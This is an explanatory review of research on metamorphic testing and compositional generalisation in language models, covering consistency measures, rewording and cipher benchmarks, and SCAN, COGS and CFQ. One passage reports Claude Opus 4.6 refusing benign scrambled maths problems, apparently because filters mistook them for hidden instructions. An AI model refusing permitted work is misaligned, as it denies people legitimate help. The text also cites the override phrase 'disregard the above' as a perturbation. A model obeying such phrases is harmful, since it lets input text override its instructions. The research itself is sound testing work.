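*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates the idea with squaring. A tester may not know the square of 4,817, but a program that squares numbers must return the same result for 4,817 and −4,817. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong.

The tester starts with a source input x₁, transforms it into a follow-up input x₂, runs the system on both and compares the outputs. The rule behind the comparison is a metamorphic relation, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write as

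Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs, such as "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁". Rₒ is the relation that the outputs must then satisfy, such as "the answers are the same". A violation occurs when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not. Rₒ can be a relation other than equality. For example, adding praise to a film review should make a model rate the review as more positive. Once a tester has written a relation, a program can apply it to any number of inputs.

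Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, give a logical example. The premises are "All birds can fly" and "Tweety is a bird", and the model must judge whether "Tweety can fly" follows. The follow-up replaces the first premise with its contrapositive, "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". In symbols,

∀x (Bird(x) → Fly(x)) ≡ ∀x (¬Fly(x) → ¬Bird(x)).

"Every bird can fly" and its contrapositive, "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", are equivalent because both rule out only flightless birds. Given that Tweety is a bird, either sentence implies that Tweety can fly, so a model that accepts this conclusion from one and rejects it from the other has made a mistake. The converse, "Anything that can fly is a bird", is not equivalent. It allows flightless birds, and Tweety might be one, so a good reasoner should change its answer. A tester who confused the converse with the contrapositive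 would wrongly count that change as an error.

### Four measures of consistency

Suppose a test has n problems with m variants each. Let yᵢⱼ be the model's answer to variant j of problem i, and let cᵢⱼ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy on variant j is Aⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ, and A₀ is the accuracy on the original problems.

- The mean accuracy drop is A₀ − (1/m) Σⱼ Aⱼ.
- Agreement is the share of pairs of variants that get the same answer: for each problem, count the pairs j < k with yᵢⱼ = yᵢₖ, divide by m(m − 1)/2, and average over the problems.
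- Worst-case accuracy is minⱼ Aⱼ, the accuracy on the variant that gives the model most trouble.
- The share solved in every variant is (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × ... × cᵢₘ).

These measures can differ widely. If a model solves 90 of 100 problems in the original wording and 90 in each of ten rewordings, its mean accuracy drop is zero and its worst-case accuracy is 90%, whichever problems it fails. The other two measures depend on how the failures overlap across wordings. The table assumes that each problem has only one tempting wrong answer.

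| Which problems the model fails | Agreement | Solved in all ten variants |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten in every variant | 100% | 90% |
| Ten at random, independently for each variant | 82% | 35% |
| A different ten in each variant | 80% | 0% |

The middle figure in the last column is 0.9¹⁰. In general, the share of problems solved in every variant cannot exceed minⱼ Aⱼ or fall below 1 − Σⱼ(1 − Aⱼ), which is zero here. This share also shrinks as the tester adds variants. With independent errors, the same model would solve 66% of problems in all of four variants but only 35% in all of ten. Scores from tests with different numbers of variants are therefore not comparable.

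Agreement, like any invariance score, takes no account of correctness. A model that wrongly answers "Unknown" to both Tweety problems passes.

### Separating wording from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same problem. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time under either of two wordings and gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong. Its answers to the two wordings will differ in 18% of comparisons (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the wording has no effect.

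Repeated sampling solves this. The tester runs each wording many times and measures three disagreement rates: D_AB between wordings A and B, D_AA between two runs of A, and D_BB between two runs of B. If P_A(y) is the probability of answer y under wording A, then

D_AB − ½(D_AA + D_BB) = ½ Σ_y (P_A(y) − P_B(y))².

The result is zero if both wordings produce the same mix of answers, and positive otherwise. In the example it is 18% − 18% = 0. If wording B instead cut the chance of a right answer to 50%, the two wordings would disagree 50% of the time, while runs of the same wording would disagree 34% of the time on average. The difference of 16 percentage points would be due to the change in wording.

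Many testers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most probable token at each step. This removes most of the randomness, but when two answers are almost equally probable, even a slight change of wording can flip the model's choice.

### False alarms in 560,000 tests

Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research and implemented 36 of them in a program called LLMORPH. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 (70B) and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and naming the relation between two things in a text. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%.

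The researchers then inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged about 62% to be genuine. Faulty transformations caused the most false alarms. For example, one "misspelling" turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from the comparison of answers. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II are related may reply "son" one time and "successor" the next, and both are correct. The 62% does not apply to the violations as a whole, because the sample weighted every combination of model, task and relation equally, regardless of how often each one failed.

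The original inputs had labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check what the method misses. In about 27% of tests, the model satisfied the relation even though its original answer was wrong. In another 11%, its original answer was right but it violated the relation, a failure that an ordinary test of the original input would have missed.

To check for randomness, Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 violations nine more times. Of these, 28% failed on all ten runs and 62% on at least six, and they concluded that randomness was not a major concern. However, repeated failure does not show that a violation is genuine, because a faulty transformation, such as a misspelling that makes a question unintelligible, affects every run. Among the cases they had inspected, 46% of false alarms from faulty transformations failed all ten times, compared with 21% of genuine violations.

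### Rewriting the logic instead of the words

To avoid faulty transformations, LGMT represents a problem as logical formulas, applies a rule that provably preserves their meaning, and has a language model translate the result back into English. Zhou and colleagues wrote 20 such rules and tested six models on 3,091 pairs of problems.

| What changes | Example | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
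| The set of premises | Two premises change places | 16.3% |
| The form of a statement | "All A are B" becomes "everything is either not A or B" | 24.8% |
| Names and properties | "TikTok is a social media application" becomes "a has property P" | 33.1% |
| The conclusion | The tester adds "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

The overall rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner. GPT-5.2 gave two right answers in 56.8% of pairs, the same wrong answer twice in 16.4%, and inconsistent answers in 26.8%.

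Zhou and colleagues compare that 56.8% with GPT-5.2's accuracy of 73.3% on the original problems, and infer that ordinary benchmarks overstate its reliability. But the 56.8% counts only pairs in which GPT-5.2 solved both versions, which is harder than solving one, even if the rewritten problems are no harder. In another 10.3% of pairs, GPT-5.2 was inconsistent and got the original wrong. If it got the rewritten version right in all of those pairs, its accuracy on rewritten problems was 67.1%, so the drop could be as small as about 6 points.

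Telling GPT-5.2 to reason step by step raised the share of pairs with two right answers from 53.6% to 56.8%, but it also raised the violation rate from 23.1% to 26.8%. The model became less consistent mainly because it repeated the same wrong answer less often. A tester who looked only at agreement would therefore have preferred the worse setting, the one without the step-by-step instruction.

The reported false-alarm rate is 1.4%, far below LLMORPH's. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 of 360 sampled violations as suspicious, and the researchers checked those 54 by hand, finding four mistranslations and one misread answer. The count omits any faulty problems that GPT-5.4 failed to flag, so the true rate is probably higher. Some of the relations also preserve meaning less reliably in English than in logic. "Five times five equals one" is false, but the premises do not mention arithmetic. If the original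 conclusion is false, "Unknown" could be a defensible answer after the clause is added, for a model that judges strictly by the premises.

### Rewordings that people might write

Teachers often reuse a problem by giving it a new story, and *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tests models on this kind of change. Claude and Gemini models wrote four new versions of each of 130 high-school competition problems, changing the names, setting and variable letters but not the numbers. Of the 34 models tested, 28 scored lower on the 520 rewordings than on the originals.

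| Model | Original problems (%) | Rewordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 |

With 130 problems and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the original score is about 3.5 points, so many of the individual drops could be due to chance. Faulty rewordings may also have contributed, even though the researchers checked the problems by hand. In one original problem, two dog walkers have 16 and 12 dogs, and the ratio between them would be the same if the first gained 4x dogs or if x dogs moved from the second to the first. That gives (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x), so x = 5. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob gives y signed copies to Alice. Signed copies do not add to her first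 editions, so the second ratio becomes 16/(12 − y), and the literal answer is 8. Kirtane and colleagues still list the answer as 5, so a model that correctly answered 8 would be marked wrong.

Most such tests use a single strength of rewording. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, instead grades changes on a ladder of five levels. The 4,473 tests start from the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and cover seven families of change: paraphrase, misspellings, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions. For most families, the level depends on the share of the character sequence that changed, s. If rᵢ is the score for test i (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), then

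Stability = Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ,

so heavily altered problems count for more. The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on unaltered problems.

The stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed under the first five families. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 1 of the irrelevant sentences, and the small phi4-mini collapsed at level 2 of the misspellings. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, but the right response is less clear in that case because a model that obeys "disregard the above" is also following its input.

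Collapse points are hard to compare between models because they depend on each model's starting accuracy. An accuracy of 65% counts as a collapse for GPT-4o mini, which started at 89%, but not for phi4-mini, which started at 72%. For unanswerable questions, the five levels also represent different kinds of flaw rather than increasing amounts of one. Level 5 consists of impossible premises, which largely explain why o4-mini's overall accuracy fell from 98% on unaltered problems to 65% at that level.

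In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) applied eight relations to seven models. They describe the models as reasoning agents, but the task was only to solve a science problem in one response. They report that smaller models can be more stable than larger ones. Qwen3-30B was stable in 79.6% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 69.7%. But in the other two families with two sizes, the larger model was more stable.

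The evidence is thin. The study used only 19 problems, and each model answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7. One version left the problem unchanged, which gives some idea of the random variation, but another added contrasting scenarios and did not strictly preserve the meaning. A response counted as "stable" if its textual similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05, so a model could change its final answer and still count as stable. De Zarzà and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that write long chains of thought.

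### Thirteen ways to scramble a problem

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) encoded problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school competition, in 13 ways that a simple program can reverse.

| Type of change | Encodings |
|---|---|
| Words replaced | "Not not" before numbers and adjectives; words swapped for opposites, with a key; words wrapped in symbols, with a key |
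| Two problems mixed | Alternating lines; alternating words; alternating characters |
| Order reversed | Sentences; words; the letters within each word |
| Text placed on a grid | A zigzag across several rows (the rail fence cipher); around the edge of a rectangle; back and forth along rows; down and up columns |

Reversing the letters of each word turns "Find the value of x" into "dniF eht eulav fo x". When the model needed a decoding rule, the prompt included the rule in plain English and an instruction to recover the problem before solving it. Each proprietary model made 8 attempts per problem, and each open-weight model (one that anyone can download) made 16.

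GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to process prompts that involved manipulating characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, but they did not test this. Refusals count as failures, so the score doesn't show whether Claude could have solved the problems it refused.

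The open-weight models had large drops, including 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored zero on alternating characters and the rail fence cipher. On the rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved no problems. The limit was 32,000 tokens, so many of its attempts probably reached it.

Age and size could account for much of the gap between the open-weight and proprietary models. The five open-weight models date from 2025 and have at most 120 billion parameters, while the three proprietary models are from 2026. These results therefore do not show that open-weight models are fragile as a class.

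### Decoding as a separate skill

To solve a scrambled problem, a model must recover the text and then do the mathematics, and the final score does not show which step failed. Suppose a model solves 80% of plain problems, decodes half of the scrambled ones correctly, and solves 80% of those. It scores 40%, although its mathematics is no worse. Golikov and colleagues supplied the rules so that models would not have to guess the encoding, but they scored only the final answers. They would have separated the two skills if they had also asked for the decoded text alone.

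Difficulty decoding the text seems to explain much of the loss. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows and 65% when it ran down and up columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid. Tokens are often whole words, so scattering the letters replaces familiar tokens with fragments. Replacing words, which leaves most of the text readable, lowered every model's score relatively little.

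Decoding is arguably still reasoning, since a model must apply a stated rule accurately hundreds of times, as in a long calculation. A low score is therefore evidence that a model cannot reliably carry out a long procedure on individual characters, but it is poor evidence that the model's mathematics depends on familiar wording, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test. Golsefid likewise distinguishes such ciphers from the natural variation in how people write. The weakness matters less in practice if a model can run code, because a short program undoes each encoding.

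### Several problems in one prompt

In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues removed the need for decoding. They put several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one prompt, had the model solve them in order, and scored only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on that problem when others came before it. The proprietary models, which they tested only on prompts with one or four problems, declined less.

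They attribute the decline to "intra-query attention dilution", meaning that the model's own earlier working draws attention away from the current problem. In three of the open-weight models, they measured how much attention went to each part of the text during the solution of a fourth problem. For one token t, the share that goes to a region R is

μ_R(t) = Σ_{j∈R} A_{t,j},

where A_{t,j} is the attention that t pays to token j. They averaged this over the tokens of the last problem and its solution, and over the attention heads in each layer, which are units that each compute their own attention weights. In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% went to the three earlier problems and their solutions.

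That figure does not establish the cause of the decline. If the four solutions were of similar length, the earlier material made up about three quarters of the text, so the models were already ignoring most of it. The decline could also come from shorter solutions late in a long response, or from attempts that reached the token limit. A direct test would be to block attention to the earlier problems while the model solves the last one, and check whether accuracy recovers.

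### Errors inserted into written steps

Earlier steps in a solution can do more obvious harm when they are wrong. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to GSM8K problems, either correct or altered, and asked them to finish. In one problem, Mona joins nine groups, each with four other players, and the altered solution begins by stating that 9 × 4 = 15. Robustness is the model's accuracy after altered steps divided by its accuracy after correct ones, so a score of 1 means the alteration did not reduce accuracy.

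A false calculation like this one lowered accuracy by 50% to 60% in small models and by much less in large ones. Leaving out steps, or adding that the problem's author believes a wrong equation, lowered small models' accuracy by about 10%. Redundant remarks lowered accuracy by 0% to 6%, too little to distinguish reliably from chance with 100 problems per type of change.

Changing the units caused losses of more than 5% even in mid-sized models. In one solution, Larry jogs for 240 minutes in total, and the altered version gives this as 14,400 seconds. The statement is still true and the answer is still four hours, so a model that gets it wrong has failed a test of invariance. The false product in Mona's problem tests something different, because the model can reach the right answer only by rejecting a line it was asked to continue. A model that can multiply 9 by 4 may still fail because it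 does not check the steps it is given.

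## Holding out combinations of familiar parts

Researchers can also test compositional generalisation by controlling the training data instead of rewording or renumbering the test problems. They divide a dataset so that every part appears in the training set but some combinations appear only in the test set. For example, if training covers "jump twice", "walk twice" and "walk thrice", the test might be "jump thrice". A network should get this right if it has learned what each word contributes, but not if it has memorised whole phrases.

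The best-known datasets of this kind date from 2017 to 2020, when researchers mostly tested small networks that they had trained from scratch.

### Commands and actions in SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that use only 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

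Here "opposite left" adds two left turns before the jump, "thrice" repeats the walk, and "and" joins the two sequences. The split determines whether this command is in the training set or the test set.

- The random split puts 80% of commands in training and 20% in the test. Even if this command lands in the test set, training will include many others with "jump opposite left" or "walk thrice".
- The length split trains on commands that need up to 22 actions and tests on those that need 24 to 48. This command needs six, so it belongs to training. One test command is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which needs 25.
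- The held-out-word split includes "jump" in training only as a command on its own, while the other verbs appear in every combination. This command therefore belongs to the test set, and "run opposite left and walk thrice" to training. Another version holds out "turn left" in the same way.

Lake and Baroni tested 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time. The table compares their best results with those from two later papers. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018, *Jump to better conclusions*) retrained similar networks with a better rule for when to stop. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025, *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*) trained a small transformer on commands in which slots replaced some of the words.

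| Split | Best score in 2017 (%) | Later scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.8 | 100 (2018) |
| Length | 20.8 | 18.1 (2018) |
| Held-out "turn left" | 90.3 | 92.0 (2018) |
| Held-out "jump" | 1.2 | 12.5 (2018), 47.8 (2025) |

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" comes from how their actions appear in the training outputs. LTURN also occurs in the outputs of other commands, such as "walk left", so the network can learn how it combines, but JUMP occurs only as the whole output of one command. When Lake and Baroni added eight combined "jump" commands to training, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but they needed far more examples than someone who had grasped the rule would. Their errors were also strange. For example, one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

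A learner that has seen "jump" only in isolation has no evidence that it behaves like "walk", so the test may be unfair. To address this objection, Loula, Baroni and Lake (*Rearranging the Familiar*, 2018) held out combinations of words that had each appeared in other commands during training. A network might train on "jump around left" and "jump right" and then be tested on "jump around right". Their results confirmed the original conclusion. Katrapati and Shrivastava's transformer scored only about 20% on this split.

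Other systems have done much better on held-out words. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) reports that a network with permutation equivariance had solved all of these SCAN tests. Swapping two verbs in the command given to such a network swaps the matching actions in its output, so if it handles "walk twice", it also handles "jump twice". This shows that the symmetry is enough to pass the tests, but the network did not have to discover it because the designers built it in. Progress on the length split was still minimal in 2020.

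### A shortcut through SCAN

Bastings and colleagues argue that a network can score highly on SCAN without keeping track of what it has already written. Most commands translate phrase by phrase, so the network can move a pointer along the command and write out the actions for each phrase. To test this, they cut the connections that feed a network's previous output back into it. On the "turn left" split, this raised accuracy from 81.1% to 92.0% in one type of recurrent network and from 59.1% to 90.8% in another.

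They then reversed the task, so that the network had to recover a command from its actions. In this version, called NACS, the network must keep track of its earlier output. The actions WALK JUMP can come from "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", so a network that has begun with "jump" must continue with "after". On the reversed "turn left" split, the networks with severed connections scored 18.6% and 16.9%, while the intact ones scored 44.1% and 55.9%.

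The objection has limits, because translating each phrase separately and joining the results is still a compositional procedure, though a shallow one. It fits the formula g(φ₁(c₁), ..., φ_K(c_K)), with g as concatenation. The shortcut also did not solve the "jump" split, where the severed networks scored below 3%. SCAN's main weakness is therefore that success on it is weak evidence of success on tasks whose parts interact more.

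### Words and structures in COGS

Kim and Linzen built COGS to cover more of English. The network must translate a sentence into a logical form, a formula that states who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that x₁ is a cat and the agent of a smiling event x₂. The numbers are word positions, counting from zero. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation set has 1,000 examples of each of 21 cases.

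Eighteen of these cases are lexical, meaning that they put a familiar word in a familiar structure where it never appeared in training. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three are structural, meaning that the arrangement itself is new. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two require deeper nesting, either of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") or of phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor"), with up to two levels in training and three to twelve in the test.

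In 2020, transformers and recurrent networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16% to 35% on the generalisation set, and almost zero on all three structural cases. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) has a table of later results, the best of which look much stronger. The table includes a standard transformer with better training settings, a meta-learning method, the pretrained model T5, and a modified transformer that also started from pretrained weights.

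| System | Phrase on subject (%) | Nested clauses (%) | Nested phrases (%) | Lexical cases (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned transformer (2021) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 81 |
| Meta-learning (2021) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 75 |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 | 83 |
| Modified transformer (2022) | 0 | 25 | 35 | 99 | 88 |

The overall score can be high even when a system fails the structural cases, because 18 of the 21 cases are lexical. A system that solved every lexical case and no structural case would score 86%. The modified transformer scored 88% overall but averaged only 20% on the structural cases, and its developers had tuned its settings on examples from the generalisation set. The retuned transformer improved from 35% to 81% through longer training and a different way of encoding word positions, so the original scores partly reflected training choices.

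Researchers also disagree about what the lexical cases show. Vegner and colleagues classify every COGS case as a test of strong systematicity because words appear in positions where they never appeared in training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that the lexical cases amount to filling in fixed templates. Both views can be right because Hadley's scale grades a sentence's novelty, not the difficulty of the method that solves it.

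### What ReCOGS changed

COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula symbol for symbol. Wu and colleagues showed that details of the notation unrelated to meaning caused many of the failures.

Each variable begins with the symbols "x" and "_", which are redundant because the number alone identifies the variable. Deleting them raised a transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences with a name such as "Paula" as the object, when that name had appeared in training only on its own.

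Deeper nesting also makes a sentence longer, and since the variable numbers are word positions, the answer needs numbers that never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences, which added longer examples and higher numbers but no deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeply nested sentences then rose far above the best published results. This fits Kim and Linzen's finding that 90.3% of errors on the nesting cases were answers that stopped too early. Only 0.5% of errors had the right structure with wrong numbers, so unfamiliar numbers alone were a minor cause.

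The evidence is weaker for phrases attached to subjects. The numbering is an obstacle here too, because phrases attached to objects come late in a sentence and so always have high numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some of these objects to the front of the sentence and added filler words ("um"), which raised the transformer's score from 0% to 20.5%. When they added sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", the transformer scored 24.7%, or 82.7% if the new phrases used the same label in the formula as the old ones. But those sentences already attach a phrase to a subject, so the transformer could learn from them much of the structure that the test was meant to withhold. The 20.5% is a better estimate of how much the numbering mattered.

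It is also debatable whether a good learner should pass this case. Languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so someone who has seen such phrases attached only to objects could reasonably conclude that subjects do not allow them.

Wu and colleagues' revised dataset, ReCOGS, drops the redundant symbols, assigns variable numbers at random, and accepts any answer that is correct once its variables are consistently renamed. It also includes the longer examples, the reordered objects and the filler words. On phrases attached to subjects, a recurrent network scored 13.4% and a transformer 4.5%. These low scores are better evidence of a real difficulty than the zeros on COGS, because ReCOGS has fewer irrelevant causes of failure. SLOG, a further dataset from 2023, adopts these changes and adds 17 new cases. Vegner and colleagues recommend it as a test of strong systematicity.

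### Measuring how new the combinations are

Researchers chose what to hold out in SCAN and COGS. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced this choice with a calculation. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each with a matching database query. A program built the questions from a set of 443 rules, so they knew exactly which rules each question used.

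The rules are the atoms, and the ways rules combine are the compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test questions could then be "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" These use the same atoms in different combinations. A good split should make the compounds in training and test as different as possible while keeping the atoms similar, so that unfamiliar atoms do not explain failure.

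To measure this, let p_k be the share of compound k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The overlap between the two sets is the Chernoff coefficient,

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α),

where α is between 0 and 1. If the two distributions are identical, each term is p_k and the sum is 1. If they have no compound in common, every term is zero. The divergence is therefore

D = 1 − C_α(P‖Q).

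Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms, which treats the training and test shares symmetrically, and α = 0.1 for compounds. When α is close to zero, p_k^α is close to 1 for any compound that is at all common in training and exactly zero for one that is absent. The coefficient then approximates the share of the test set made up of compounds that occurred in training, regardless of how often they occurred there.

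A dataset with two compounds, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", illustrates the difference. Both sentences contain the same three atoms, so the atom divergence is always zero. If the test set consists entirely of "Mary loves John" and this sentence makes up a share s of the training set, the compound divergence is 1 − s^0.1.

| Share of "Mary loves John" in training | Compound divergence (α = 0.1) | The same with α = 0.5 |
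|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.1, a 1% share in training removes most of the divergence. This suits a test of new combinations because a network may learn a sentence from a few examples.

Real questions contain many overlapping compounds, so Keysers and colleagues weight them to avoid counting nearly the same combination twice. Their program builds a split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding questions to each in turn. At every step, it picks the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes a question it added earlier to avoid getting stuck. With the atom divergence held to at most 0.02, the compound divergence reached about 0.7. Putting the questions with the longest queries in the test set gives a compound divergence of only 0.18.

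| Network | CFQ, random split (%) | CFQ, high divergence (%) | SCAN, high divergence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 1.2 |

Across many splits of CFQ, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same relationship for architectures designed for compositional generalisation. A typical error was to leave out part of the question, such as "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name.

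However, divergence does not fully determine how hard a split is. The three high-divergence splits of CFQ all had divergences between 0.69 and 0.71, but the networks scored between 29% and 37% on one of them and, judging from their averages across all three, below 14% on average on the other two. Kim and Linzen add that such a split need not correspond to any clear linguistic difference. A low score on one shows that a network struggles with new combinations in general, whereas a COGS score can show which construction causes the trouble.

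### Five separate tests

A single score may also combine several abilities, so *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) proposed five tests on an artificial task called PCFG SET, in which the network applies a series of operations to a string. For example, if "reverse" reverses a string and "echo" repeats its last letter, then "reverse echo A B C" gives C C B A.

| Test | What it examines |
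|---|---|
| Systematicity | Whether the network can combine two operations that training showed only in other combinations |
| Productivity | Whether it can handle longer series of operations than any in training |
| Substitutivity | Whether its answer stays the same when a synonym replaces an operation |
| Localism | Whether it gives the same answer for the whole series as when it works out the inner part first and uses the result |
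| Overgeneralisation | Whether it applies a general rule to exceptions in the training data before it learns them |

Substitutivity and localism are metamorphic relations. The overgeneralisation test treats a certain kind of error as evidence that a model has learned a rule, much as a child who says "goed" shows knowledge of the past-tense rule. In the productivity test, models train on examples with up to eight operations and are tested on examples with nine or more.

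Vegner and colleagues judge that the systematicity test probably requires only weak systematicity. The training and test sets have the same limits on length and nesting, so most operations will have appeared in training in most of the positions where they occur in the test.

These datasets rank networks in quite different orders, according to a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues that Vegner and colleagues cite, which suggests that they don't all measure the same ability. In the CFQ results above, for example, the recurrent network did worst on the high-divergence splits of CFQ but best on those of SCAN, although Keysers and colleagues used the same method to build both sets of splits. Researchers who claim that one architecture is "more compositional" than another should therefore name the test they used.

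### Combination leakage in pretrained models

Combination leakage undermines all these designs when the model is pretrained. A researcher can keep "jump twice" out of the prompt, but pretraining almost certainly included the phrase. In the formula for compound divergence, p_k should include the pretraining data, so nobody outside the developer can calculate it. In the toy example, a training share of just 1% reduced the divergence from 1 to 0.37. A split that looks demanding may therefore test only combinations the model has already seen.

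Publishing the training data would not fully solve the problem. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, note that such collections are so large that one can hardly check for more than exact matches. They therefore ask instead whether a model that has the parts of a question can handle the whole. In one example, the parts are "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" Together with their database queries, these contain everything needed to write the query for the combined question of who is married to Robinson's child and is also a parent of Malia Obama.

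F₁ scores, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then 0.09 as the questions became less similar to the examples used to prompt or train the models. Even when the prompt contained all the necessary parts, the best score on the easiest set was 0.57. Leakage cannot explain these failures, but difficulty with the query language could at least partly explain them.

### Asking for the rule instead of the answer

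Xu and colleagues show a language model every example in a small dataset, with no held-out split, and ask it to write a program that describes the rules. If the model has recognised the parts, it can write a short program; otherwise it must list the examples or make mistakes.

The idea comes from a theory by Elmoznino and colleagues, which defines the compositionality of a dataset as K(Y)/K(Y|X). K(Y) is the length of the shortest program that produces all the outputs, and K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces them given the inputs. No general method can compute these lengths, but the length of any correct program is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

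The task of Xu and colleagues turns a string of four letters into a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string has two possible letters, which gives 16 inputs, and each letter determines four cells. To ignore differences in coding style, the researchers convert the model's program into a table of mappings. If mapping z connects n_z letters to m_z cells, the table's size is

L(P⁺) = Σ_z (n_z + m_z).

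The ideal table has a mapping for each of the eight letters, and each one connects a letter to four cells, so its size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A table that lists all 16 examples has size 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every example that the program gets wrong adds 20, the cost of listing it in full, so the total is L(P) = L(P⁺) + 20E(P), where E(P) is the number of errors. The score is then

C(P) = 100 × (320 − L(P)) / 280,

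with L(P) limited to the range from 40 to 320. The ideal program scores 100 and a correct list of examples scores 0. Each error costs about 7 points.

Xu and colleagues varied which cells each letter controls. In the row layout, the first letter controls the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on. The block and column layouts do the same with 2 × 2 blocks and columns. In the shuffled-row layout, each letter still controls one row, but not in order. In the random layout, each letter controls four cells scattered over the grid. The table gives average scores for the six reasoning models they tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

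| Model | Rows | Shuffled rows | Blocks | Columns | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 26.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-Plus | 44.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 56.7 | 19.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 73.2 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 76.6 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 79.0 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |

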